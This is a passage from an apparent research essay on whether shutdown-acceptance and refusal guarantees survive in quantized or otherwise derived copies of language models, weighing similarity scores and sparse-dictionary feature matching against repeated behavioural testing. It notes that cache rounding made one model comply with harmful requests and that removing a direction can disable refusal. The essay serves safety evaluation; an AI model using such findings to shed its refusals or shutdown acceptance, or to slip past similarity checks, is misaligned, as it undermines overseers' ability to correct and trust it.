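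High average similarity doesn't establish that two models are the same, because it can hide a change in the one feature that matters for shutdown. Even with identical weights, behavior can differ. Rounding Qwen-2.5-7B's cache made it comply with hundreds of harmful requests.

The guarantee carries over only if someone tests the relevant property in the derived model. If the original evidence was behavioural, this means running the same tests under the conditions in which people will use the derived model, including its bit width and cache settings. Suppose a laboratory ran 3,000 shutdown scenarios without a failure. It can then be 95% confident that the failure rate in scenarios of this kind is below

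3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

This limit applies to the model the laboratory tested. Making the same statement about a 4-bit copy requires testing it on another 3,000 scenarios, unless there is independent evidence about how often such copies lose the property.

Similarity scores could provide that evidence if researchers calibrated them by measuring how similar many derived models are to their sources and testing whether each derived model still accepts shutdown. If models above a certain score almost never lost this property, a high score would justify fewer tests on the next model of the same kind. None of the studies discussed here has calibrated scores this way for shutdown or any other safety property.

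If the original finding was about an internal mechanism, someone has to test that mechanism in the derived model. For example, if a laboratory found that removing a certain direction stops its model from refusing, it would need to remove that direction in the derived model and check that the effect is the same.

### What feature matching can add

The best argument for feature matching is that it can help developers decide what to test. They can't repeat every safety test on every copy, but they can compare features to get a short list of likely changes. For a quantized copy, they could run the source model's dictionary on both models and rank the features by how much their activations changed. They could then choose topics for behavioural tests from the texts that activate the most affected features. Features with low peak activation deserve particular attention because Duan found that they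 were the most fragile.

The same approach can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, such as the copyright-refusal feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in GPT-OSS. If comparing a model with a version derived from it showed that a feature related to shutdown requests had changed, the developer would know which tests to run first.

The main argument against using feature matching to judge whether two models are the same is that nobody seems to have published error rates for doing so with sparse dictionaries. The sparse dictionary studies discussed here report how many features match, but not how often matching would correctly or falsely identify two models as the same. Liu and colleagues describe model fingerprints based on weights, activations, gradients and outputs, but none based on dictionary features.

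This criticism doesn't apply to every method that matches parts of models. The tests of Zhu and colleagues match neurons and have excellent error rates, but they rely on the order or consistency of the matches, not on how many neurons have a close counterpart. CREF uses concept directions, which are more similar to dictionary features, and its false-alarm rate was 97.9% at a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold might improve it, but the result shows how easily unrelated models can look alike when the comparison uses concepts that most language models learn.

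A fair test of dictionary matching would need many pairs of models with known histories, including pairs trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It would also need several dictionaries per model, since changing only the random seed used to train a dictionary can leave many features without a match. Researchers would choose the threshold for calling two models the same on some model families and measure the error rates on others.

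Even with low error rates, feature matching could miss the change that matters. For example, a dictionary comparison may not detect the kind of constant shift in activations that seems to underlie subliminal learning. A changed feature therefore justifies running a particular test, but finding no changed features is a poor reason to skip one.
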